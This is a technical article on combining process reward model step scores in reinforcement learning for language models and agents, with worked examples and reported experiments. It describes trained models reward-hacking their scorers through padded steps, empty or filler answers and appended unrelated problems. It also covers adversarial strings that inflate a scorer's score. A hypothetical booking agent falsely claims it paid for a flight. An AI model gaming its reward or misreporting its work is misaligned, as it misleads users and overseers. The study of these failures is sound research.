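Here $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the agent's expected return if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then follows its current policy $\pi$, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is its expected return if it follows $\pi$ from $s$ onwards. The advantage is how much taking the action changes the expected return. It shrinks towards zero as the agent adopts the action, just as trainers praise a behaviour less once the learner has mastered it. The advantage already includes the action's later consequences, so an algorithm can use it to adjust the policy directly, without adding up the feedback that follows.

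The researchers showed what can go wrong otherwise by testing a rival method, TAMER, on a small wheeled robot. TAMER treats each piece of feedback as a measurement of how much reward an action deserves. The trainer first gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, and later a single reward for the same behaviour. The robot then drove off, because the single reward was smaller than the earlier total and lowered TAMER's estimate of how much reward staying still deserved. With the researchers' own method, any reward for staying still made the robot more likely to do it.

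Adding up comparisons is not always harmful. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) includes a proof that if feedback exactly equals the advantage under the current policy, the feedback on later steps averages zero. Adding it to an earlier step's credit then contributes noise but no bias. Exact advantages would not create a profitable loop either. The dog would lose by walking away from the house what it gained by approaching it, leaving only the real value of walking in a circle, which is zero or negative. The +1.20 in the experiment by Ho and colleagues therefore shows that human feedback is a lopsided comparison in which praise outweighs criticism. A PRM that predicts approval as a probability makes this worse because it has no negative scores to cancel the positive ones.

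Treating a comparison as a reward can also work well. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines algorithms that assume people choose between two stretches of behaviour by adding up the rewards in each, when people are really judging how far each falls short of the best possible decisions. The paper aims to explain why this mistaken assumption often works in practice.

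### Padding in mathematics

The clearest evidence from language models comes from mathematics. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a reward of 5 for a correct final answer, plus a PRM's score of up to 1 for each step ($\lambda = 0.2$ in the notation above). Six extra steps with scores near 1 would therefore add more reward than a correct final answer.

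| Reward used in training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 24.90% |
| Correct final answer only | 30.58% |
| Correct final answer plus a learned score for the whole solution | 30.57% |
| Correct final answer plus PRM scores for each step | 11.16% |

The last figure was measured after the first of five passes through the training data. Gao and colleagues reported this result because accuracy fell significantly in later passes. Adding the PRM had left the model less than half as accurate as it was before training.

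As training went on, the model wrote longer solutions with many more steps. One solution, to a question about the tenth term of a sequence, began with the steps "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula". These contain no mathematics, but the PRM scored them at 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96. Towards the end, the steps were just single words and an emoji, with scores between 0.12 and 0.20. The solution's return was 146.42. Since no step could earn more than 1, it must have had at least 147 steps.

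The high scores for empty opening steps are the PRM's own errors, and a policy can exploit such errors even when step rewards aren't summed. The low scores at the end show the problem with summing more clearly, because the PRM rated those steps as poor, yet each one still added more reward than stopping would have. A hundred steps at 0.12 add up to 12 points, more than twice the reward for a correct answer. A more accurate PRM would therefore not solve the problem unless it gave useless steps a score of zero or below.

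The PRM's training labels may have made this problem worse. A program labelled a step correct if at least one of eight attempts to continue from it reached the right answer. A pointless step in the middle of a sound solution would usually pass this lenient test, because a model can still finish the problem from there.

Gao and colleagues confirmed the effect without any training. They padded a correct solution but left its mathematics unchanged. In one version they added lines such as "Step done" and "Step end" after the working, and in another they repeated a step from the middle. Both versions received far higher summed PRM scores than the original. Their two fixes, Clip and Delta, limit how far the sum can grow. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites another study that also identified summing step rewards as a primary cause of reward hacking with PRMs.

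### Why averaging is not enough

Dividing the total reward by the number of steps prevents it from growing without limit, but the policy still controls the number of steps. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that models trained on mathematics have learned either to add many correct but unnecessary steps or to write extremely few, in both cases without getting more answers right. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) observed both behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter model, under two rewards that each involved dividing by the number of steps.

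Their PRM wrote out a check of each step and then gave a verdict on the whole solution. One of the rewards they tried was

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y,$$

where $n$ is the number of steps, $k$ is how many of them the PRM marked correct, and $y$ is 1 if it accepted the solution and 0 otherwise. Suppose a solution has four sound steps and one mistake. The first term is then worth 0.32. If the model splits the four sound steps into nineteen, the same term rises to 0.38, with the mistake still there. Rahman and colleagues call this step inflation. They give the example of a problem about number bases that the model solved in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later on, with the same correct answer both times. The longer version spent separate steps on remarks such as the need to understand the notation.

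This inflation is much milder than the padding caused by summing step rewards, because the first term can never exceed 0.4 and extra steps add no reward once the PRM finds no mistakes. Still, this reward gave the worst test accuracy of the four designs the researchers compared. A second design credited a step only when the PRM's mark for it agreed with the result of the whole solution. Without a penalty on the number of steps, this design also led to longer and longer solutions, because the PRM missed most errors in very long ones.

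Step reduction is the opposite problem, in which the model uses too few steps. In a third design, each correct step earned $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of steps in the solution. A correct step therefore earned a tenth of a point in a ten-step solution but a full point in a one-step solution. The model learned to put its entire solution inside one pair of step markers. The PRM still tried to divide the text into parts, but it usually marked the first part correct, which was enough to keep the reward positive.

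The third exploit in *ScalePRM*, solution appending, arose when the reward was the PRM's verdict alone, with no credit for individual steps and no rules about format. The model learned to attempt the set problem and then add an unrelated one that it could solve. In one case it answered 2.5 to a question about a walk whose correct answer was 204, then multiplied a small matrix by a number, and received the full reward of 1.0. For the versions that checked each step, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero. The added problem raised the reward because the PRM judged it instead of the set problem, so changing how step scores are combined would not have helped.

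Rahman and colleagues stopped solution appending by requiring exactly one marked answer with nothing after it. With that rule in place, training on the verdict of their best PRM gave an average accuracy of 47.4% on six sets of competition-level problems, compared with 43.9% when the reward was a check against the known answers. So a model that checks individual steps can supply a useful reward in mathematics, at least when the reward does not depend directly on the number of steps.

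### An agent that stopped finishing

Unlike models solving mathematics problems, agents often have to decide when to stop. A student project from a 2026 Stanford course on reinforcement learning studied this decision in code repair. The students left a 7-billion-parameter coding model unchanged and trained a controller with about 7,000 parameters to tell it what to do next. The controller could choose among eight actions, such as editing the program, writing a new test, running the tests or stopping. It had at most 20 steps per problem, and it earned the success reward of 1 only if it chose to stop while all the visible tests were passing.

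One version of the reward added small bonuses and penalties meant to encourage careful checking. For instance, the controller gained 0.02 for running the tests after an edit, 0.05 for adding a valid test and 0.10 if a new test exposed a bug, and it lost 0.02 for repeating an action. The students trained five controllers with this reward from different random starting points, and none of them solved any of the 29 problems held out from training. Choosing actions at random solved about 48% of these problems, and a controller rewarded only for success solved about 74%.

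The controllers averaged 14.5 steps per attempt, compared with 5.2 for a version whose only addition to the success reward was a penalty for using resources. Running the tests made up 31% of their actions instead of 8%, and stopping made up 4% instead of 19%. Early in training, before their success rates collapsed, four of the five controllers were solving more than three-quarters of a smaller set of problems. They had therefore learned to do the task before they learned to avoid finishing it, much like Knox and Stone's cars. Success rates collapsed even though the students had already closed one loophole by giving the testing bonus only once after each edit.

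This course project used a very small controller, a short training run and a single set of bonuses, and the students did not test which bonuses were responsible. The bonuses came from fixed rules rather than anyone's approval. Beyond the mathematical results, the project shows an effect on stopping. A model can pad a mathematics solution and still give the right answer, but an agent that keeps putting off its last action never completes the task. The booking agent's last action is taking payment, which earns the reward for success but also ends the conversation that supplies its mood scores.

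## Changing how step rewards are added up

A developer whose agent pads its conversations can keep the same scorer and change how its scores are combined. The three booking attempts provide a quick test of each method. When every turn scored 0.5, plain summing at $\lambda = 1$ gave 2.5 to A (a booking in three turns), 4.0 to B (eight turns of chat and no booking) and 5.0 to C (five turns of chat, then the booking). A useful fix should at least rank A above B, and ideally it should also stop rewarding the delay in C. The calculations below keep $\lambda = 1$ and use no discount unless stated. Most of the training results come from mathematics tasks.

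### Rewarding changes in the score

The oldest fix bases the agent's reward on how much the score changes instead of how high it is. It came from work on reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to the true one to speed up learning. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to a short line of positions in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The agent loses 1 point for each move, gains 100 for reaching the goal, and gets a bonus of 3 for each move in the right direction. Moving forward then earns 2 points and moving back loses 1, so the agent can gain a point on every round trip without ever reaching the goal. If it also lost 3 points for moving back, each round trip would lose it 2 points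 overall, the same as without the bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. Let $s_0$ be the conversation before the agent's first turn and $s_t$ the conversation after turn $t$. The designer gives every such state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds to the true reward

$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

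This extra reward doesn't change which policies are best, whatever potential the designer chooses. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus for moving between states can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

The theorem works because the extra rewards cancel when the algorithm adds them up. Each potential enters once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives in a state, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves:

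$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential of the final state is zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent has not acted yet in $s_0$, so this term shifts every policy's expected return by the same constant. Nearly optimal policies therefore stay nearly optimal too.

Suppose the company uses the mood score as the potential and the user starts at 0.5. The extra rewards then add up to −0.5 in all three attempts, so the totals are 0.5 for A, −0.5 for B and 0.5 for C. B can no longer beat A, whatever the value of $\lambda$. C ties with A because the true reward counts only whether the agent made the booking. A company that also cares about speed has to include it in the true reward, for instance by discounting. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a booking on the third turn is worth 0.81 and a booking on the eighth is worth 0.48,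 while the extra rewards still total −0.5 in both cases.

It is easy to forget to set the last state's mood score to zero. If that state kept its score, the mood rewards would add up to the final mood minus the starting mood, and the agent could gain by leaving the user happy but without a ticket. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the theory, warns that a learned potential will not necessarily end at zero, so the designer has to set it to zero there. The emotional-support systems *MICA* and *EIBench* also reward changes in a user's state, but their rewards add up to the user's overall improvement. That suits a system meant to comfort people, but it would still reward a booking agent for the user's good mood at the end.

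The theorem is about which policy is best, and Bahrpeyma stresses that it does not establish that shaping helps an agent learn. After turn $t$, the remaining extra rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_t)$ whatever the agent does next. An algorithm that credits each turn with its full return therefore learns nothing new from the extra rewards about which turn to choose, though they may reduce noise. They can help an algorithm that looks only a few steps ahead or relies on learned estimates of future reward. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a simple learner with these rewards makes the same updates as one whose initial estimates include the potential, so the potential acts as a first guess that experience can correct.

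A good first guess would be the expected true return, which in the example is the chance of a suitable booking. Mood is a poor guess because a compliment about Lisbon raises the potential without making a suitable booking more likely. An algorithm that looks only one turn ahead may therefore favour compliments until it has learned what follows them. The guarantee means that compliments bring no lasting advantage, but it doesn't limit how much training the agent needs to learn this.

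Developers often retrain a PRM while the policy learns, which also changes the potential. The guarantee still holds if each difference uses the first state's score at the time the agent left it and the next state's score at the time the agent reached it. It fails if a program stores old conversations and later recomputes only one of the two scores.

Recent papers on language agents more often use ideas from the theorem than apply it in full. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which trains a controller for the software around a language agent, includes a version of the theorem for tasks of fixed length, but its experiments set every potential to zero and reward only the quality of the finished task. *PGPO* (2026) estimates potentials for agents' multi-turn tasks by comparing groups of attempts that pass through the same state. It uses the one-step differences in potential to decide how much credit each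 action gets, whereas the theorem covers differences added to the reward. A simpler alternative is to give a bonus only once, for example by rewarding the booking agent only the first time the user sounds pleased. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that this stops the agent from collecting the same bonus repeatedly but can still change which attempts it prefers.

### Clip and Delta

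Gao and colleagues designed two repairs after their mathematics model had learned to pad its solutions. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from every PRM score and replaces anything above zero with zero:

$$r_k = \min(p_k - \eta,\; 0),$$

where $p_k$ is the PRM's score for step $k$. No step can now add to the total, so the model gains nothing from extra ones. With a suitable threshold, most steps get zero and only those that the PRM considers poor cost anything.

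At $\eta = 0.5$, every turn in the booking example gets 0, and the totals are 1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. At $\eta = 0.7$, every turn gets −0.2, and the totals become 0.4, −1.6 and −0.6. An agent that gave up after one turn would then get −0.2, which is better than C even though C ends with a booking. Setting the threshold too high therefore replaces the incentive to pad with an incentive to quit. Clip also treats good and bad moods differently. A compliment earns nothing extra, but news that a fare has sold out still lowers the agent's reward if it pushes the mood below the threshold.

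Delta pays each step the difference between its own score and the next one. For a solution with $K$ steps,

$$r_k = \begin{cases} p_k - p_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ p_k & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K. \end{cases}$$

The last step gets no PRM reward because the reward for a correct answer already covers it. The other scores cancel, leaving the first step's score, $p_1$, which cannot exceed 1. In the booking example, the totals are 1.5 for A and C, and 0.5 for B.

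Delta resembles potential-based shaping, but it subtracts the next step's score from the current one instead of the reverse. When the step rewards are summed, shaping leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the policy cannot influence, whereas Delta leaves the score of the first step. An agent can therefore raise its total by writing a first step that scores highly.

Delta may also leave an incentive to delay. Gao and colleagues proved that the return from any step before the last is that step's own weighted score plus the success reward, while the return from the last step is only the success reward. Suppose the booking agent can take payment now or chat for one more turn first. Taking payment now returns 1, while chatting returns 1.5 if the booking still goes through. An algorithm that credits each turn with the return from that point on would then favour the chat, even though A and C have equal totals.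 Gao and colleagues' mathematics models kept their accuracy with Delta, but an agent that chooses when to stop may be better able to exploit this incentive.

They tested both repairs on the 1.5-billion-parameter model that had collapsed with raw PRM scores. The table gives the model's accuracy on the MATH test set, first when it always chose the most likely next token and then when it sampled at random from its predictions.

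| Reward used in training | Most likely token | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Correct answer plus Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Correct answer plus Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Correct answer plus Clip, then Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |
| Correct answer plus standardised PRM scores, after 2 passes through the data | 29.66% | 27.14% |
| The same, after 5 passes | 12.36% | 12.84% |

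Standardizing the PRM scores, a common way to stabilize training, only delayed the collapse. A fixed penalty for each step was no more reliable, because it could still favour padded solutions in Gao and colleagues' test with artificial padding. Clip and Delta prevented the collapse, but the PRM then contributed little. Across six models with up to 7 billion parameters, using both beat the success reward alone on five when the models output their most likely token, by less than one percentage point each. With random sampling, it did better on all six, by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

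### Valuing a step by the worst score still to come

Developers who use a PRM to choose among finished solutions often rate each one by its worst step, since one mistake can ruin a proof. Training by summation asks for something different, as Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, pointed out. Their method, PURE, brings the worst-step rule into training. If $w$ is the step with the lowest score in a solution of $n$ steps, the return from step $t$ is

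$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

The worst step and those before it share responsibility for its score because they led to it. Later steps get none because they can no longer change the minimum. The return stays within the range of a single step's score, however long the solution is.

To avoid rewriting the training algorithm, Cheng and colleagues leave the summation in place and transform the scores beforehand:

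$$r_i^{*} = \frac{\exp(-r_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(-r_j/\tau)}\; r_i.$$

The fraction is a softmax, a set of weights that add up to 1, with a minus sign so that the lowest score gets the largest weight. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour the lowest score. At the paper's usual setting of $\tau = 0.1$, the weighting turns scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 into about 0.0003, 0.009 and 0.098, which add up to 0.107, close to the true minimum of 0.1.

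All turns in the booking example score 0.5, so the step rewards add up to 0.5 whether there are three turns or eight. The totals are 1.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 1.5 for C. Under the exact rule, an extra turn can never raise the minimum. The softmax version is a weighted average, so extra turns with higher scores can raise it. If one turn scores 0.5, adding fifty turns that score 0.9 raises the result to about 0.69. That is still far less than the sum of the scores, and the weighted average can never exceed the highest single score.

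Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on about 8,000 competition-style problems. They trained their PRM on the human step labels in PRM800K. One version of the training used only rewards from the PRM, while another added a reward for matching the known answer on 800 of the problems. When step rewards were summed, training of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at step 25, even with the added answer reward. By step 80, the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training.

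| Reward used to train the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 39.5% |
| Answer checks on all problems | 48.3% |
| PRM only, worst-step rule | 49.3% |
| PRM on all problems plus answer checks on 10%, worst-step rule | 53.3% |

Runs that used the PRM with the worst-step rule also matched the accuracy of answer checks alone after about 30% as many training steps. The 5-point lead in the last row calls for some caution because one benchmark, AMC23, accounts for 4.5 of those points. Accuracy there rose from 60.0% to 82.5%, while the other four benchmarks changed little. The reported figures also come from the best saved version of each model. On the other two models, the combination still beat answer checks by 3.8 and 2.7 points.

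The researchers describe three ways their models exploited the PRM, each with a different cause. One was thinking without solving. Asked to evaluate a trigonometric expression, a model listed seven planning stages, such as converting one kind of term to another, but calculated nothing. This happened because the step rewards were summed. In one training example, with three planning steps followed by six steps of working, summation made the planning more likely and the faulty working less likely, so the model could improve its return by leaving out the working. The worst-step rule made every step in that example less likely, especially the first mistake.

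Another reward hack was to write the whole answer as one step. This came from the baseline, the typical reward that the algorithm subtracts to decide whether an attempt did better than expected. In one version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted an average from every step, so solutions with more steps lost more reward. The model learned to avoid the blank lines that marked the end of a step. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by computing the baseline per token, with the maximum permitted length in the denominator.

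In the last exploit, the model wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing instead of an answer. The PRM gave this a high reward because it scores each step from the text before it, so the missing solution doesn't lower the score. Training with the PRM alone eventually led to this behavior. On the mathematics models it began at about training step 270, much later than the collapse under summation. The worst-step rule doesn't prevent this, because if an attempt has only one step and that step scores well, the minimum score is high.

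Cheng and colleagues found that checking answers on 10% of problems prevented this outcome, but the checks did not prevent it reliably in a later test. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) ran the PURE code with a larger PRM, also trained on PRM800K's human labels. All three policy models came to write empty or extremely short responses, with or without the answer checks. One of them collapsed within 50 training iterations when the PRM supplied all the reward. In one run on the smallest model, the collapse came earlier with the checks than without them. The researchers suggest that a different weighting or a larger share of checked problems might have helped.

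They had better results with a PRM trained on a language model's own estimates of where the first mistake was, without human labels. Both mathematics models completed training on this PRM alone with no sign of hacking. After about 100 iterations, however, the general-purpose model began to write one correct step and stop. Asked for the sum of the values of $n$ that satisfy $|2n-7|=3$, it set out the two possible equations, solved neither, and got a score of 0.99. The two PRMs shared a base model and solutions, and in a further test Gadetsky and colleagues traced the difference between the two kinds of hack mainly to the labels. The effect of changing the arithmetic therefore depended heavily on the PRM.

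### Making the step rewards cancel out

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, adapted two shaping methods to the case where a program can check the final answer. The simpler one, Generalized Reward Matching or GRM, lets the designer pay extra rewards during an attempt as long as the agent has paid all of them back by the end. An earlier paper on the method, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), proves that every valid scheme of this kind is equivalent to some potential-based reward. For language models, Forbes and colleagues subtract the attempt's average PRM score from every step:

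$$F_t' = F_t - \bar{F}.$$

The step rewards now add up to zero, regardless of the number of steps. In the booking example, the totals are 1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C, the same as with no step rewards.

Subtracting the average can still shift credit between the turns of one attempt. Suppose three turns score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, and the low score comes after the agent tells the user that the cheap fare has sold out. After subtraction, the rewards are 0, −0.3 and +0.3. They sum to zero over the attempt, but an algorithm that used only each turn's own reward would discourage the agent from passing on the news.

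The other method, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), corrects only the step rewards that would put a wrong attempt ahead of a right one. Let $U$ be the PRM reward that an attempt collects from some point onwards, and let $U^{*}$ be the most that the agent has collected from that point, or zero if that is negative. If the answer is right, ADOPS raises the step's reward where necessary so that $U$ is at least $U^{*}$. If the answer is wrong, it lowers the reward where necessary so that $U$ is at most $U^{*} + 1 - \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. A right answer also earns 1 for success, so its total is always at least $\epsilon$ higher than a wrong answer's.

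In the booking example, $U^{*}$ at the start is 4.0, which is the sum of step rewards for B and also for C. If A diverges from B and C at the first turn, ADOPS raises the sum of A's step rewards from 1.5 to 4.0. The totals become 5.0 for A, 4.0 for B and 5.0 for C. B keeps all its points for chatting, but it no longer scores higher than a conversation that ends in a booking.

Forbes and colleagues checked the methods on about 84,000 written solutions to 5,750 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject test. Each line of reasoning already had a label of 1 for good or −1 for poor. For every question, they added the labels to the reward for a right answer and found which attempts had the highest total. The percentages below are shares of all attempts.

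| Step rewards | Right answer, ranked top | Right answer, ranked lower | Wrong answer, ranked top | Wrong answer, ranked lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 7.4% | 44.8% | 3.2% | 44.6% |
| Delta | 51.6% | 0.6% | 13.5% | 34.2% |
| GRM | 52.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 47.8% |
| ADOPS | 52.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 47.8% |

Every right answer should rank equally at the top. Under the original labels, most ranked lower because other attempts had collected more points for their reasoning, and about three in ten of the top-ranked attempts were wrong. Delta ranked almost every right answer at the top, but it also put more wrong attempts there than the original labels did. For an attempt of two or more steps, Delta's total is the label of the first step plus 1 if the answer is right. A wrong attempt with a good first step can therefore rank top when no attempt at that question succeeded. Some of Delta's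 errors may be of this kind, which is less serious because no right answer was displaced.

GRM's perfect results follow from the arithmetic. If the step rewards add up to zero, an attempt's total is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, so right answers always rank above wrong ones. Forbes and colleagues did not train a model on these rewards. They checked a fixed set of attempts, which cannot show whether a policy would learn faster or what new behaviour it would find.

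The emotional-support study *EIBench* gives some evidence from training, because its model improved most when the researchers subtracted each dialogue's average step reward. However, the goal was a simulated user's emotional state, and there was no task to complete. *UserRL* (2025), which trains agents to interact with users over several turns, tried different ways of transforming turn rewards, and one quickly led to training collapse.

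### A false report that pleases the user

All these repairs rank A above B when the company checks whether a booking exists. A fourth attempt, D, is harder to handle. Over three turns, the agent tells the user that it has found the perfect flight, reserved it and paid, when it has done none of this. The user is delighted, and every turn scores 0.9. The table compares D with the honest three-turn booking in A, using a threshold of 0.5 for Clip.

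| How the scores combine | A, step rewards only | D, step rewards only | A, booking checked | D, booking checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1.5 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Mood as a potential | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Clip | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Worst step | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Average subtracted | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If nobody checks the booking, the worst-step rule gives D, the attempt that lies, 0.9 and A 0.5. Delta also ranks D higher. Accepting the agent's own report as proof of success adds 1 to both scores, so D stays ahead. With a real check, the worst-step rule ranks A higher at $\lambda = 1$, but ranks D higher once $\lambda$ exceeds 2.5. Plain summing ranks D higher at $\lambda = 1$ even with the check.

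Potential-based shaping and subtracting the average preserve the ranking that the true reward would give, so they never favor D. But without a check of the outcome, the true reward is missing and every attempt ranks the same, so they don't favor A either. ADOPS cannot calculate its corrections without this check, because they depend on which attempts succeeded. The methods with the strongest guarantees therefore need a reliable check of the outcome, but people are most tempted to use approval as a reward in tasks that don't have one.

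The worst-step rule can also penalize honesty more than plain summing does. Suppose A includes the news that the cheapest fare has sold out, and the user's mood drops to 0.2 for that turn before recovering. Plain summing would take 0.3 off A's step rewards of 1.5, a loss of one-fifth. Under the exact worst-step rule, A's step rewards fall from 0.5 to 0.2, a loss of three-fifths. D still gets 0.9, because the user will not find out about the missing ticket until after the last score.

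## How agents exploit the errors of a learned step scorer

Even if a travel company removes every incentive to pad a conversation, it could still train a bad agent because some of the step scores are wrong. A PRM learns from a limited sample of steps, and its mistakes may be rare on similar steps. But training moves the policy towards the highest-scoring steps, which include those the PRM overrates. For example, the booking agent might have 1,000 possible next messages, and the PRM might greatly overrate ten useless ones, scoring them above all the others. The PRM would be about 99% accurate on a random sample of these messages, but a policy that has learned to send the top-scoring message would always send a useless one.

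### An agent whose score rose as its success fell

In the text game ALFWorld, an agent does household tasks, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet, by typing commands like "go to shelf 1". It gets at most 30 actions per task. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to play the game, using a PRM of the same size.

The method, AgentPRM, needs no human labels. The current policy attempts the tasks many times, and a program records these attempts, called rollouts. For each situation $s$ and action $a$, the program finds the set $\mathcal{D}(s,a)$ of rollouts in which the agent took that action in that situation. It then averages their returns from that point:

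$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}(s,a)|} \sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}(s,a)} G_t(\tau),$$

where $G_t(\tau)$ is the return in rollout $\tau$ from that step onwards. The only reward comes from completing the task. If four rollouts reached the same point and picked up the same mug, and three of them went on to succeed, the target is 0.75 before discounting. The PRM learns to predict these targets, so it forecasts success and does not measure anyone's approval. To train the policy, the algorithm samples two responses to the same situation, ranks them by PRM score and makes the higher-ranked one more likely.

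With a PRM trained on 10,000 rollouts, the agent's success rate reached 82%, then began to fall after 400 training steps and ended at 70%. Its PRM score on validation tasks rose throughout. Since this PRM was trained to predict success itself, the decline came from errors in its predictions rather than a badly chosen target.

Even with ten thousand rollouts, many of the targets are noisy. Two rollouts share a situation only if everything before it matches, so many actions appear just once. The target for such an action is roughly 1 or 0, depending on how that one rollout ended. If the action's true chance of success is 70%, the standard error of its target is 0.46. Averaging over 16 rollouts would reduce this to 0.11. More rollouts therefore leave fewer overrated actions for the policy to find, and they also cover more situations.

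Another of Choudhury's runs with 10,000 rollouts shows the effect of noise. The policy's success rate fell from 64% to 32% before recovering. Choudhury then blended the targets with estimates from 70,000 rollouts of a separate reference policy, and the success rate rose steadily to 82%. The blend also changed what the targets measured, so the amount of data was not the only difference.

A second problem is that the PRM predicts how well the old policy would do. As the policy changes, it reaches situations that the old policy's rollouts never covered, and collecting more of those rollouts cannot fix this. Choudhury therefore collected new rollouts after each round of training and retrained the PRM on them. An action that the old PRM overrated now appears in the data with its real results, and its score drops. Success levelled off within each round and rose again after retraining, from 64.9%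 at the start to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1%.

Constantly measuring success to detect over-optimisation takes a lot of resources. Choudhury tried using an ensemble, a group of scorers trained on different parts of the data, hoping that their scores would reveal the problem, but all the scores kept rising. Although splitting the data makes the scorers' random errors differ, every part came from the same policy and left out the same situations.

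A large general-purpose model can have the same weakness as a small PRM. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) studied a 9-billion-parameter agent that edited film trailers with media tools. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored every turn, and Gemini 3.1 Pro helped grade the finished work on some tasks. Early on, the turn scores improved the agent's use of tools and encouraged it to look at the footage. Later, the scores kept rising while the agent reasoned at excessive length, repeated tool calls and completed fewer tasks.

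Adding up turn scores cannot explain those repeated calls, because the algorithm compared each turn's score with the scores of other attempts at the same turn and never credited a turn with later scores. Gemini 3.8 Flash probably overrated the redundant turns themselves. Reducing the weight on turn scores to zero between the 20th and 30th of 50 updates gave the best overall result, 0.447 on the study's scale, compared with 0.413 for outcome rewards alone. On the longest tasks, the figures were 0.293 and 0.201. Keeping the weight fixed gave worse results than outcome rewards alone on three of the four task types.

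### Three tests of mathematical scorers

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly available PRMs for mathematics. Two are from Skywork and have 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They predict success, and their score for the last step serves as the score for the whole solution. The third, a 7-billion-parameter PRM from Qwen, looks for the first error, and its lowest step score serves as the score for the whole solution.

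The researchers first edited existing solutions and recorded how the score changed. Four kinds of edit left the reasoning intact, so a good scorer's score should not change. The other four broke the reasoning or its connection to the question, so the score should drop sharply. The table shows the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the two 7-billion-parameter scorers.

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
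|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make it more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Pair it with an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Style had almost no effect on either scorer's scores. Broken reasoning affected them unevenly, and Qwen's scores hardly changed when the question was missing. The paper's text describes Skywork as reliably penalising unrelated questions and Qwen as largely failing to penalise them, but the averages show a larger drop for Qwen.

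In the next test, the researchers used the scorers' internal calculations to search for short strings that would raise the score of a flawed solution. They optimised each string on eight solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a hard American school competition, and added it to eight flawed solutions from the 2025 competition. With strings of 100 tokens, the smaller Skywork scorer's average on the 2025 solutions rose from 0.31 to 0.92. These strings were mostly connecting words and formatting. The larger Skywork scorer's average rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and Qwen's fell from 0.29 to 0.25.

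Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the Qwen scorer resists this kind of attack. However, its average score on the solutions used for the search also fell, from 0.66 without any added text to 0.44 with it. The search ended with a lower score than it started with, which suggests it worked poorly, so its failure is weak evidence that no string can raise the score.

In ordinary training, a model then learned a much simpler way to get a high score from the Qwen scorer. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 problems, with a PRM's score as the only reward. Within 100 training steps, the reward from the Qwen scorer reached 1.0 while accuracy was 0%. The model answered every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This scored well because the scorer checks only for mistakes, and the sentence contains none. The models trained with PURE's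 worst-step rule also learned to write nearly empty replies.

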